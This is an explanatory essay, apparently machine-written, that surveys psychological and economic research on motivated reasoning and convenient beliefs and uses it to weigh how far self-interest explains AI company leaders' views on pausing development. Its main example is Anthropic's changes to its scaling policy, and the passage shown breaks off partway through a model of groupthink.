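# Motivated reasoning in executive judgment, and how far it explains the views of AI company leaders

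## What motivated reasoning is, and the question about AI company leaders

Motivated reasoning occurs when people's wish to reach a particular conclusion biases how they handle the evidence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists demonstrations on topics as varied as gun control, veganism and the COVID-19 pandemic. Executives are an obvious group to suspect of it, since their pay and past decisions give them reasons to prefer certain conclusions.

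One example is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which voluntarily ties its safeguards to what its models can do. That December its chief science officer, Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told US senators that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this pause commitment, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that it did not lower its existing safeguards. Kaplan told TIME, in an interview that Futurism quoted, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues at more length that if one developer paused while others with weak protections carried on, the world could end up less safe.

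Both of Kaplan's statements read as sincere, and the later one suits a company that makes its money from the models it trains. Did new evidence change Kaplan's mind, or did the company's interests? Kaplan's view may also have changed little. In the 2023 statement, Kaplan already warned that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the best ones.

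A convenient belief is one that favors the interests of the person or firm that holds it, whether or not it is true. It can be hard to tell which beliefs are convenient, so anyone who calls a belief convenient needs to name the interest it serves. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His essay announcing the delay called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry should slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence of a firm's interests, but Amodei's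 essay also describes candidates who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so caution has commercial uses too.

### The basic terms, with coffee

Suppose someone who drinks five cups of coffee a day reads that a new study has linked coffee to poor health. This reader may want to know whether coffee is harmful, whatever the answer, which psychologists call an accuracy goal. The reader may also have a directional goal, which is a wish to reach a particular conclusion, in this case that coffee is harmless. Hutmacher and colleagues, who also use a coffee drinker as their example, treat the two goals as separate, so a person can hold both strongly at once, though they note that some researchers put them at opposite ends of a single scale.

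Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, used the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning driven either by a wish to be accurate or by a directional goal, which is a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Much of the later work builds on that paper, but most researchers now use the term only when a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate. People who suspect an executive of motivated reasoning have this narrower sense in mind.

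The coffee drinker also has a prior belief, which is what they thought about coffee before they saw the study. Prior beliefs cause most of the trouble in the field. Someone who has read twenty reassuring studies can reasonably doubt a twenty-first that disagrees, with no wish involved, but someone who loves coffee and has read nothing may doubt it just as much. An onlooker who sees only the doubt can't tell whether it comes from a wish or a prior belief. This is called observational equivalence, which means that two explanations predict the same behavior.

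Even people who strongly want to believe something need a reason that seems fair to them, a limit called the plausibility constraint. To conclude that coffee is healthy, the drinker might object that a study's sample was small, or that heavy coffee drinkers also tend to smoke. Such objections are easy to find when the evidence is one weak study, but they run out when ten large trials all agree. In Kunda's account, people who work within this constraint keep an illusion of objectivity because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different reasons.

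Critics usually cite money as the motive that would bias an AI executive's reasoning, but Hutmacher and colleagues put more weight on identity. They suggest, while asking for more research, that people distort evidence most when it threatens something central to how they see themselves. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which Amodei writes was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. A founder who gave away every share could still strongly want to believe that.

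### Four explanations of a convenient belief

Suppose a company leader says that a pause by one company would do harm, a view that suits the leader's own company. There are at least four explanations for why the leader says this, and they predict different things.

The leader may have wanted the conclusion and reasoned toward it. In that case, the belief should shift when the leader's interests shift, even if the evidence stays the same. The leader should also show selective scrutiny, examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. For example, they would look for flaws in a report that recommends pausing but accept an equally weak report that recommends carrying on. Since motivated reasoners believe their own conclusions, the same view should appear in private conversation and internal plans. Because of the plausibility constraint, the leader should also give up the view once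 the evidence against it is strong enough.

The leader may instead have responded soundly to evidence. In that case, the change of view should follow some news, and people who have the same information but no stake in the company should move in the same direction. The leader should also have a record of following evidence to conclusions that went against their own interests. Outsiders can find it hard to identify the relevant news. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on Anthropic's revised policy, writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that the revision came mainly from design flaws that had shown up in use. If so, the relevant evidence is largely the company's own experience, and an outsider can't easily check whether a disinterested person would have drawn the same lesson from it.

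The leader may also not believe what they say. Strategic speech is saying what serves one's interests without necessarily believing it, and it should vary with the audience, so that investors hear one thing and regulators another. Psychologists have looked for this by comparing what people say in public with what they say in private. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, describe a study in which participants claimed more credit for their group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when the whole group would see them. They seem to have toned down a flattering belief in public to avoid looking boastful. So public statements can be more or less self-serving than private ones, and a modest public statement doesn't rule out a self-serving private belief. This makes executives' beliefs hard to study, since outsiders have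 mostly public statements to go on.

Finally, leaders may share a belief through selection, without anyone changing their mind. People who already held the belief took the job, and people who found it implausible went to work elsewhere. If so, each person's belief should predate the job and hold steady while the company's position shifts as people come and go. Karnofsky may be a case of this. He helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its own policy. He writes that getting responsible companies to slow down alone was never part of the plan as he saw it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, readers checked this against his earlier writing and disagreed about what it showed. One quoted a passage about delaying development "if needed", which did not mention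 what rivals were doing. A reply quoted a later passage from the same piece that allowed for escape clauses if a rival who ignored the commitments got close to building something more capable. Even a well-documented prior belief can be hard to interpret afterward. Selection also explains only why a company's leaders share a belief, not how each of them came to hold it, and a wish may have played a part in that.

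These explanations don't exclude one another. Shepperd and colleagues review both the motivational and the cognitive causes of self-serving judgments, and think all of them contribute. All four explanations could be true of one executive, who might take a job partly because the company's argument already seemed right, then meet some real evidence in its favor, skip the checking they would have given a less welcome finding, and later overstate their confidence in the conclusion to a committee of politicians. The practical question is how much each contributed, which is much harder to decide than whether a motive was present.

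### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if someone proved that a leader's belief came entirely from wishful thinking, the belief might still be true. A coffee drinker who badly wants coffee to be harmless may be right, because whether coffee harms people depends on what it does in the body. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

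What convenience does affect is how much a listener should learn from the leader's say-so. Bayesian updating, which means changing the probability of a claim according to how well the claim predicts the evidence, makes this fairly precise. Say a listener gives a 40% chance to the claim that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, and then hears a company leader endorse it. If the leader would endorse the claim 90% of the time when it is true and also 90% of the time when it is false, the endorsement carries no information, and the listener should stay at 40%. If the leader would endorse it 90% of the time when true but only 60% of the time when false, the listener should move up to 50%:

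(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5

Bias reduces how much a leader's endorsement of a claim should raise our confidence in it, in the worst ordinary case to nothing. The endorsement would count against the claim only if the leader were more likely to endorse it when it is false than when it is true, which is a much stronger accusation than bias.

Anyone can check the leader's arguments, however, without trusting the leader. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland (2026) did so on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland rejects the claim that pausing is undesirable. The group thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious and to buy time to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks development should resume only if the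 talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless. Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, a question whose answer doesn't depend on the size of Amodei's shareholding. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore that a slowdown in one country won't be enough. Amodei's position would look much better if a year or two would do.

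By contrast, one commenter in the LessWrong discussion was astonished that people could write so much about the revised policy without mentioning the obvious financial conflicts of interest. Those conflicts are fair to mention and a good reason to read the company's arguments closely, but they don't show whether a pause by one company helps.

Another reason to be careful with the accusation is that critics of AI companies may have the same bias. They have reputations and past predictions to defend, and some of their beliefs are convenient too. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue that people see others as more prone to this sort of bias than they are.

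### The history up to 1990

The idea that wishes shape belief is much older than psychology. Hutmacher and colleagues quote Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that once people have adopted an opinion, because others accept it or because it pleases them, they draw everything else in to support it. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, trace the modern version to Freud's work on unconscious drives, from which it spread to social psychology and even to research on perception. According to Kunda, early researchers took the effect for granted, but in the 1970s they met a serious objection. Miller and Ross, in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975), reviewed the evidence that people credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure. They found some support for the claim about success but very little for the claim about failure, and they proposed that even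 taking credit for success might need no motive. People generally expect what they do to succeed, so they see success as their own work and failure as an accident. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made similar criticisms in 1980. By 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi had concluded that experiments of this type could not settle whether motives were involved, because each side could explain any result the other produced. Molden and Higgins describe what followed as an "uneasy armistice".

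Interest revived in the later 1980s, when psychologists began to ask how motives could affect reasoning. Following a suggestion from Tetlock and Levi, Anderson and Slusher (1986) built a model of the process instead of treating motive and cognition as competing explanations. In their model, a motive first influences which background knowledge people bring to mind, and people then use that knowledge to choose an explanation. In her 1990 review, Kunda applied a similar idea to a much wider range of research and argued that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can justify them. This gave researchers something more specific to test than the claim that people believe what they like. But it did not resolve the objection from the 1970s. Hutmacher and colleagues, writing 35 years later, still list the problem of telling motivated reasoning apart from other processes among the field's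 three main open questions. Most of the research they review comes from social and political psychology, where an experimenter can often decide who has something at stake, which nobody can do with the founders of an AI company.

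## The view that people reason toward what they want, within limits

In Kunda's account, what people want to be true affects which memories they search, which rules of inference they apply, and which new beliefs they build from them. Each step can look sensible, so the bias is hard to catch, both for the person reasoning and for anyone who checks their work.

### The process step by step

Suppose a chief executive wants to launch a product in the spring, but the engineers report that it has failed a test. The executive searches their memory for anything relevant, and wanting to launch biases the search. They quickly remember two earlier products that sold well after failed tests, but not one that the company had to recall.

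The wish also affects how the executive interprets the failure. Most managers know that a single failed test can be a fluke, and that a single serious fault can be reason enough to stop. Both rules are sound, but the wish leads the executive to think of the first.

Next, the executive combines these pieces into a theory that nobody at the company held a week ago, perhaps that the product's buyers are experts who would spot a fault early. In Kunda's view, one of the newer parts of her account was that people who lack a justification can often make one out of things they already know.

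Finally, the executive considers whether the case would persuade a dispassionate observer and, if so, concludes that the product is ready. If the product had caught fire in every test, the executive could not make such a case and would have to accept a delay.

The executive feels objective throughout, with some reason, because the memories are real and the rule about flukes is correct. The mistake comes from what the executive didn't think of, which is hard for anyone to notice.

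The wish may do much less than this. Kunda suggested that it might only determine which question people ask. An executive who wants to launch would ask whether the product is ready, while one who wants to delay would ask whether it is unsafe. The question alone could then bias the answer, because people tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, whether or not they want it to be true. In 1989 Rasyid Sanitioso asked some people whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. Those asked about extraversion remembered more extraverted things about themselves and rated themselves as more extraverted.

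Kunda couldn't tell from the evidence of the time whether people's wishes affect only which question they ask first or also lead them to keep asking more. For example, someone who finds nothing wrong with a report's method might go on to ask whether its author is competent, and then whether the results are weak.

One experiment she describes suggests a remedy. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied people who judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views. Telling them to be objective and unbiased made no difference, as one would expect if they thought they already were. But the bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

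### Evidence for memory, new beliefs and rules

Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) tested the claim about memory. They led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall how they had behaved in the past. Participants led to value introversion recalled more introverted memories and were more likely to start with one. In another study, which timed the answers, such participants were quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones. The timing helps rule out the possibility that people were just listing flattering memories to make a good impression, because speed is harder to fake.

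The researchers decided which trait each person would want to have, so the two groups had no reason to differ in their actual pasts. But the effect had limits. When the researchers selected extraverts and introverts in advance, the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value.

An experiment by Klein and Kunda (1989) shows people forming new beliefs to support a conclusion they want. Participants expected to play a history trivia game either with or against a man they had just seen get a perfect score. Those who expected to play with him rated his ability at history higher than those who expected to play against him did. The future opponents also thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck played a larger part in it. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive, but the future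 opponents couldn't deny that he had done well, and they still rated him above average.

The evidence on rules of inference includes a case where a wish improved people's reasoning. Ginossar and Trope (1987) used a standard puzzle about a hit-and-run accident, in which a witness says that the car was green. Suppose that 15% of the cars in the city are green, and that the witness gets colors right 80% of the time. Most people answer that the car was probably green, because they consider the witness and ignore how rare green cars are. The correct answer takes both into account:

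(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41

When the experimenters asked participants to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they did use the information about how common green cars were. They gave much lower estimates of the probability that the car was green when green cars were rare. They apparently knew the rule all along and used it once it helped their client. Looking for bad arguments may therefore fail to detect motivated reasoning, since participants reasoned better when playing the lawyer. Kunda pointed out, however, that playing a lawyer may have made people think harder in general, and that the harder thinking may have just happened to help the client.

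### Selective scrutiny

Most of the research concerns how people judge evidence that others give them. In a 1987 study by Kunda, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as less serious. The men are a useful comparison because heavy caffeine users of both sexes presumably start with similar opinions of caffeine, but only the women had something to fear from the article.

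The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They chose people who were for or against capital punishment and gave each of them two studies with different methods, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Participants raised reasonable objections, such as a small sample, badly chosen cases or a failure to control for other causes, but they raised them against whichever study contradicted their view. By the end, the two sides were further apart than at the start.

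People tend to forget that after reading only one study, participants on both sides moved toward its conclusion, even when they disliked it. They resisted once the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms. Kunda took this as a sign that people try to be rational, since the participants accepted unwelcome evidence when they couldn't refute it.

Medical tests let researchers observe what people do as well as what they think. In two studies from the 1980s that Kunda describes, participants took a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who were told they had it rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those who were told they didn't. *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff's (2025) doctoral thesis on motivated reasoning, describes a 1992 experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez randomly gave participants good or bad news from identical tests. The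 participants who got bad news worked harder to disprove it, for example by testing themselves again.

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "can I believe it?" about claims they like and "must I believe it?" about claims they dislike. A single piece of support is enough for them to answer yes to the first question, and a single flaw is enough for them to answer no to the second. Almost every claim about a complicated subject has some support and some flaws, so which question people ask can determine whether they believe it.

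Jettinghoff's own experiments mostly address the first question. In one of them, 1,185 Americans read five weak pieces of information about why Black Americans are imprisoned more often than white Americans, such as the opinions of a pastor and a nurse. Each piece blamed either an unjust system or Black people themselves. Participants then said whether a perfectly logical truth-seeker would use it as evidence. The odds of their saying yes were about four times as high when the piece supported their own view. When Jettinghoff repeated the experiment with 1,247 people, the odds were about eight times as high. The information was weak whichever side it supported, so people accept bad evidence that they like as well as finding fault with good evidence that they dislike.

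### More reasoning, or different reasoning

Psychologists have disagreed about what people are doing when they examine unwelcome news harder. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues thought that people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever conclusion they want, but stop if they reach a welcome answer and carry on if they reach an unwelcome one. Kunda agreed that wishes can make reasoning longer or shorter, but thought that they could also directly affect which beliefs and rules people use when they reason.

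The people who retested themselves after bad medical news fit Kruglanski's account, since they did more of the same thing. The capital punishment experiment seems to fit Kunda's better, because participants applied standards to one study that they didn't apply to the other. But people would also find more flaws in the unwelcome study if they just spent longer on it. A better experiment would give people opposite wishes and test whether they use different but equally complex rules. Kunda noted that neither of the studies available to her on rules of inference did this.

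The two accounts call for different remedies. If people only examine unwelcome reports for longer, a company could fix the problem by giving every report the same number of reviews. If they also choose their standards to suit the result, the company would need to write down what counts as a good test before anyone sees the outcome.

Asking people to think harder might not help. Kunda suspected that a strong accuracy goal could make the bias worse in people who also had a directional goal, because more thorough reasoning would turn up more justifications for the conclusion they wanted. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this.

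### How careful checking can favor the wrong answer

Unequal checking can do a lot of damage even if every single check is honest. Suppose a company is considering a plan that is in fact too risky, and that any one review has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. The company accepts approvals as they come. When a review rejects the plan, however, the managers worry that the reviewers missed something, and they ask for a second opinion. The chance that the bad plan gets through is now the chance that the first review approves it, plus the chance that the first rejects it and the second approves it:

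0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.51

The company has done more checking, but it is now more likely than not to approve a bad plan. The probability rises to 66% if the managers are willing to ask for a third opinion, and to 76% if they are willing to ask for a fourth.

Nobody in this story did anything that looks wrong. The reviewers were honest, and asking for a second opinion on an important decision is normally good practice. An auditor who read the file would see that the company had examined the plan twice, which looks more careful than examining it once. To find the problem, the auditor would have to look at many plans and notice that approvals never got a second review.

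The same effort can improve decisions if the company applies it evenly. Suppose it gives every plan two reviews and uses a third to settle disagreements. The chance of approving the bad plan then falls to about 22%.

Retesting rejected plans also makes an approval weaker evidence for an outsider. Suppose a single review passes 70% of sound plans and 30% of plans that are too risky. An outsider who thinks a plan is equally likely to be either should become 70% confident that it is sound after hearing that it passed one review. If the company gives rejected plans a second try, 91% of sound plans and 51% of risky ones eventually pass, so the outsider's confidence should rise only to 64%. A final rejection becomes stronger evidence, because the plan has failed twice in front of people who hoped it would pass.

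These calculations assume that the reviews are independent. Reviewers who share a blind spot will tend to repeat each other's mistakes, which makes the second review matter less. The result would be worse than 51% if the managers picked a second reviewer who already liked the plan. It can be reasonable to recheck only the rejections if turning down a good plan would be much worse than approving a bad one. But a company that believes this should be able to say so before the first review comes back.

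### Which step has the best support

Kunda was more confident that wishes affect people's conclusions than about how they do it. She thought the evidence for biased search through memory was mostly indirect, and called the case for her model "by no means ironclad".

The largest body of evidence is about how people judge information. Jettinghoff cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues of 51 experiments on politics, which found that people judged otherwise identical information more harshly when its conclusion didn't suit their side. Selective scrutiny is therefore the step with the strongest evidence that the pattern exists. The objection about prior beliefs is also most serious here, since people on opposite sides of politics differ in what they already think as well as in what they want. The memory experiments are less open to that objection because the experimenters created the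 wish themselves, but Kunda had only a few of them.

Kunda also left out research on which information people choose to look at, so her account covers only how they reason about evidence they already have. Executives have more control than most people over what evidence they see, because they decide which reports to commission, whom to invite to a meeting and when to stop asking questions. An executive can avoid bad news by never ordering the study that might produce it, instead of finding fault with the study afterward.

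### Whether people believe they are objective

Kunda's account depends on people wanting to see themselves as objective. If that's right, nobody would acknowledge that their evidence doesn't support something they believe. But Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people acknowledge this fairly often when they think the belief is morally good to hold.

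The researchers first asked 347 Americans about claims such as that God exists, that people have free will, and that genetically modified food is safe. In one version of the survey, based on Kunda's dispassionate observer, participants imagined telling a perfectly logical listener everything they knew, and estimated how likely the listener would then think each claim was. They believed 90% of the claims that they thought their evidence favored, and only 17% of the rest. But when they thought believing a claim would make them much better people, they believed it 43% of the time even if they thought their evidence didn't favor it. They also felt fairly justified in doing so, at about 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Once the researchers took moral value into account, participants didn't make the same exception for beliefs that would only make their lives easier or make them more popular.

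People might be wrong about their own evidence, so the researchers next tried to produce a bias and see whether people noticed it. They chose two real studies from the 1990s on tipping in Houston restaurants, with very similar methods. One reported that ethnic minorities left smaller tips than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each of the 1,070 participants read about one of the studies. Some learned only its methods and aims, while others also learned its results.

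Participants who learned that a study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who hadn't seen the results. Learning the results of the other study made almost no difference. Prior beliefs are an unlikely explanation, because people in a pilot survey had guessed, if anything, that Black customers tipped less. The researchers then asked participants how much their judgment had been affected by the thought that it is disrespectful to form beliefs about how people tip based on their race. The group that had marked the study down gave an average answer of 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 among those who had read only its methods and aims. Across all groups, 74% said this thought had influenced them by the right amount.

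In another experiment with 700 people, 70% accepted the study that found no racial difference, and only 53% accepted the one that found a difference. People usually see more bias in others than in themselves, but participants who did not accept the racial difference said that respect had influenced them about as much as it had influenced everyone else.

The last experiment showed that this isn't limited to one side of politics. Its 800 participants answered questions about medical care for teenagers with gender dysphoria, which is distress about a mismatch between a person's gender identity and the sex recorded at birth. Some participants worried more about teenagers who might have treatment and regret it, and others about teenagers who might need it and never get it. Each group was slower to accept findings that, if wrong, would lead to the mistake it feared more. Both groups tended to report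 this influence, and more than three-quarters of participants said they had given each concern the right weight.

These are good experiments, but they show less self-knowledge than the phrase "aware of their bias" suggests. In the tipping study, the rating dropped by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The awareness results are group averages, so they don't show that any particular person noticed a bias as it happened. Participants had also just said how disrespectful they thought such beliefs were, and the researchers reminded them of that answer before asking whether it had influenced them. Someone who had rejected the study could have inferred that it probably had. Cusimano and Lombrozo conclude only that people are sometimes aware of their biases and sometimes not.

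People apply similar standards to each other. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020), participants asked for less evidence from other people when a belief was morally good to hold. Jettinghoff describes an experiment by the same researchers in which strong evidence suggests that someone's friend possessed cocaine. Participants agreed that a detached observer should believe it, but said that the person should believe in their friend's innocence out of loyalty. But people don't always put loyalty first. In *Children and adults think truth-seeking should prevail over partisanship* (Rottman, Favilla and colleagues, 2026), a study of 632 American adults and young children, participants sided with people who break with their own group's mistaken view in search of the truth.

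In later work, Jettinghoff asked people directly what factual beliefs should rest on and found three broad groups. "Empiricists" gave accuracy clear priority, "moralists" also wanted beliefs to fit their moral values, and "indiscriminates" accepted emotional and, to a lesser degree, social reasons as well. The sizes of the groups varied a lot between samples, but empiricists never made up much more than a third, which is a problem for any theory that assumes everyone needs to feel objective.

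He then tested whether people live up to their own standards. In two experiments, each with more than 1,200 people, participants took a test of a mental skill and received a false score that was either better or worse than they expected. On average, those with bad scores came to see the skill as less useful than those with good scores did. When Jettinghoff looked at the groups separately, only the indiscriminates clearly showed this pattern, and they had already said that such influences were acceptable. But the overall effect was small, and empiricists made up only about a tenth of the sample in one experiment, so a modest bias among them would have been easy to miss.

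In the experiments on imprisonment, by contrast, empiricists were as ready as moralists to count a weak anecdote as evidence when it supported their view, and in the first experiment they were clearly more ready to do so than the indiscriminates. In the second, Jettinghoff also asked participants how they had reasoned. Those who said that their moral values should influence them were more biased, which suggests that they knew about their bias and approved of it. But people who said that they had stayed completely rational and logical were no less biased than anyone else, so some of them seem to have had the illusion of objectivity that Kunda described.

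### Leaders with a moral mission

Kunda's account and the findings of Cusimano and Lombrozo lead to different expectations about the leader of a company with a moral mission, such as Anthropic. Suppose the leader demands much stronger evidence for a report that the company is doing harm than for one that it is doing good. On Kunda's account, the leader doesn't see the double standard and would want to correct it if someone pointed it out. Cusimano and Lombrozo's findings suggest that a leader with a moral reason for the double standard might defend it instead. The leader might say that wrongly stopping a careful company would leave the field to careless ones, so it is right to ask for more proof before believing anything that would make the company stop.

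If so, an argument with such a leader would have to be about which mistake is worse. Asking them to imagine the opposite result would not help, because they have not overlooked anything. A critic who thinks an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a delay also has a moral reason to demand more evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous, and may say so openly.

Neither side is necessarily unreasonable. Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether people should reason this way, and they note that some philosophers think a belief that could harm society needs stronger evidence. That rule makes sense for deciding how to act, but it works less well when a leader is telling other people how likely something is. Suppose a leader privately puts the chance of a serious accident at 10% but says 3% in public because a higher figure might lead to a harmful pause. A regulator who hears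 3% will then weigh the harm of a pause again, not knowing that the leader has already counted it. This would be strategic speech, but if the same concern had lowered the leader's own estimate, the leader would be sincere and the regulator would be misled in the same way.

Nobody in these experiments ran a company or stood to make money from the answer. The leader of an AI company may have both moral and financial reasons to want the same conclusion. People seem more willing to approve of a moral influence on their beliefs than a convenient one, so a leader could be open about the moral reason and still fail to notice the financial one.

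## The view that convenient beliefs serve a purpose

Kunda described how people reach the conclusions they want, but that doesn't explain why anyone would want a belief that might be wrong. Believing that coffee is harmless doesn't make it safer to drink. Economists mostly answer that a belief can be pleasant or useful to the person who holds it. Some biologists and psychologists think instead that people deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others.

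### Beliefs that comfort or motivate

People sometimes avoid information, even though in standard economics more information never hurts because people can ignore what they don't need. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free, accurate test. It also describes two experiments that gave participants feedback on how their IQ ranked against others in the group. Afterward, participants who believed they ranked high were willing to pay to learn their exact rank, while those who believed they ranked low were willing to pay to avoid learning it. The exact rank had little practical use, so those who wanted to avoid it were apparently protecting their feelings.

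In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole gave three reasons why people might prefer a flattering view of themselves to an accurate one. It feels good, helps them convince others, and motivates them to finish difficult projects. Bénabou and Tirole put the most emphasis on motivation, which matters because people give too much weight to the present and abandon sensible plans.

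Suppose a founder is planning a project that will take 40 units of effort and bring a reward of 100 if it succeeds. In advance, the founder thinks the work is worth doing if the chance of success is above 40%. When the time comes, the effort is immediate and the reward is far away, so the reward feels half as large and the founder will do the work only if the chance seems to be above 80%. If the real chance is 60%, a founder who knows this gives up on a project worth finishing, while one who believes the chance is 85% finishes it. But if the real chance is 20%, the founder with the same inflated belief spends effort on a project that isn't worth it.

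This theory also predicts that people will sometimes be too pessimistic. A student tempted to coast may do better by believing that the last exam was easy and the next one will be hard. So the bias should change direction depending on which belief helps, whereas a built-in tendency to optimism would not. By the same reasoning, an executive who worries about staff slowing down might come to overestimate how close the company's rivals are.

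In the 2002 model, reasonable people can fool themselves by making themselves less likely to remember bad news. But they know they have this habit, so they partly discount their happy memories. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

Suppose that 100 managers take a test and 50 of them pass. Half of those who fail manage to forget it or explain it away, so 75 managers now remember passing. If these 75 know how common such forgetting is, each should put the chance that they really passed at 50 in 75, or about 67%. The other 25 know that they failed. Three-quarters of the group now think they probably passed, although the average estimate across all 100 is still 50%, which matches the true pass rate. The managers who really did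 pass can no longer be sure of it.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) assumes that people don't know they are biased. People in the model enjoy looking forward to good things, and the only limit on their optimism is the bad decisions it leads to. A small departure from the best decision does very little harm, while even a little extra hope is pleasant straight away, so some bias is usually worth having.

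In one of their examples, people can bet for or against a risky asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of them think the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% think it is 38% and bet against it. Both groups can look forward to winning, so the wish for comfort can produce opposite convenient beliefs about the same facts.

### A simplified version of the trade-off

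A simple formula can illustrate how the benefit of a belief trades off against the cost of being wrong. Suppose the true probability that a product is safe is p, and an executive believes it is b. The executive gets a benefit s for each unit of belief, but distorting the belief costs c/2 times the squared error. The executive's net benefit is then:

s × b − (c/2) × (b − p)²

This is largest when a little more belief would add exactly as much cost as benefit, which happens when s = c × (b − p). The chosen belief is therefore:

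b = p + s/c

If p is 0.3, s is 0.2 and c is 1, the executive believes there is a 50% chance that the product is safe. If c rises to 4, the belief falls to 35%. Quadrupling the penalty for errors cuts the bias to a quarter of its size but doesn't remove it. A little optimism is tempting because, when c is 1, moving from an accurate 30% to 31% brings a benefit of 0.002 and a penalty of only 0.00005.

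The published models are more complicated than the formula. The formula penalizes any error in a belief, whereas Brunnermeier and Parker's model penalizes only the bad decisions that result. In their model, a belief that affects no decision could be far from the truth, although people can't believe something impossible, such as that they will win a lottery without a ticket. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can't choose a belief directly. They can only affect whether they remember a piece of news, and they then make sensible inferences from what they remember. The formula also gives the same bias whatever the truth is, and it breaks down if p + s/c is more than 1.

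All these models imply that people will distort a belief more when being wrong harms them less. An executive who is wrong about next year's sales will hire too many people or too few, and will find out fairly soon. If the same executive wrongly believes that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, the harm may come years later and fall mostly on other people. So we might expect executives to be more realistic about sales than about their company's effect on the world. But executives who care about the public, or about how they will be remembered, would suffer more from the second mistake. Nobody has measured s or c for any AI executive, and a critic who can choose these values after seeing what an executive believes can explain any belief.

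Experiments can at least show whether changing people's stakes changes their beliefs. Bénabou and Tirole describe one from 2011 by Guy Mayraz, who randomly assigned participants to be "farmers" or "bakers" and paid them for accurately forecasting the price at which they would later trade. Participants tended to forecast prices that suited their role, and the forecasts varied with how much money was at stake. Because the roles were assigned randomly, differences in prior belief can't explain this.

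Another study followed squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land more or less at random. The new owners came to believe more strongly than their neighbors without title that people can succeed on their own. This fits the idea that people adopt beliefs that suit their position, but the owners may also have learned something true from owning land about how much effort can achieve.

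### How denial spreads through a company

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, moves from individuals to groups and asks when one person's denial makes their colleagues more likely to deny the same thing. In his model, people work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop putting in effort, or deny it and carry on. What each person finally receives depends on both their own effort and everyone else's. Nobody has inside information for the others to copy, and nobody is rewarded for agreeing with the group.

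Carrying on after bad news sometimes still helps the group. Bénabou's example is bank employees who make ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. If some of them are too optimistic and keep working hard, the bank does better. Its prospects then become easier for the others to face, so they are less likely to fall into denial themselves.

It's different if the bank has bet heavily on risky loans that are going bad. Every colleague who ignores the warnings and makes more of these loans adds to the eventual losses. As more people do this, the truth becomes more frightening, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to look away. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial therefore spreads when it is harmful and tends to die out when it is useful.

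In the harmful case, the same company can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if:

(1 − q) × (H − L) < k × (−L)

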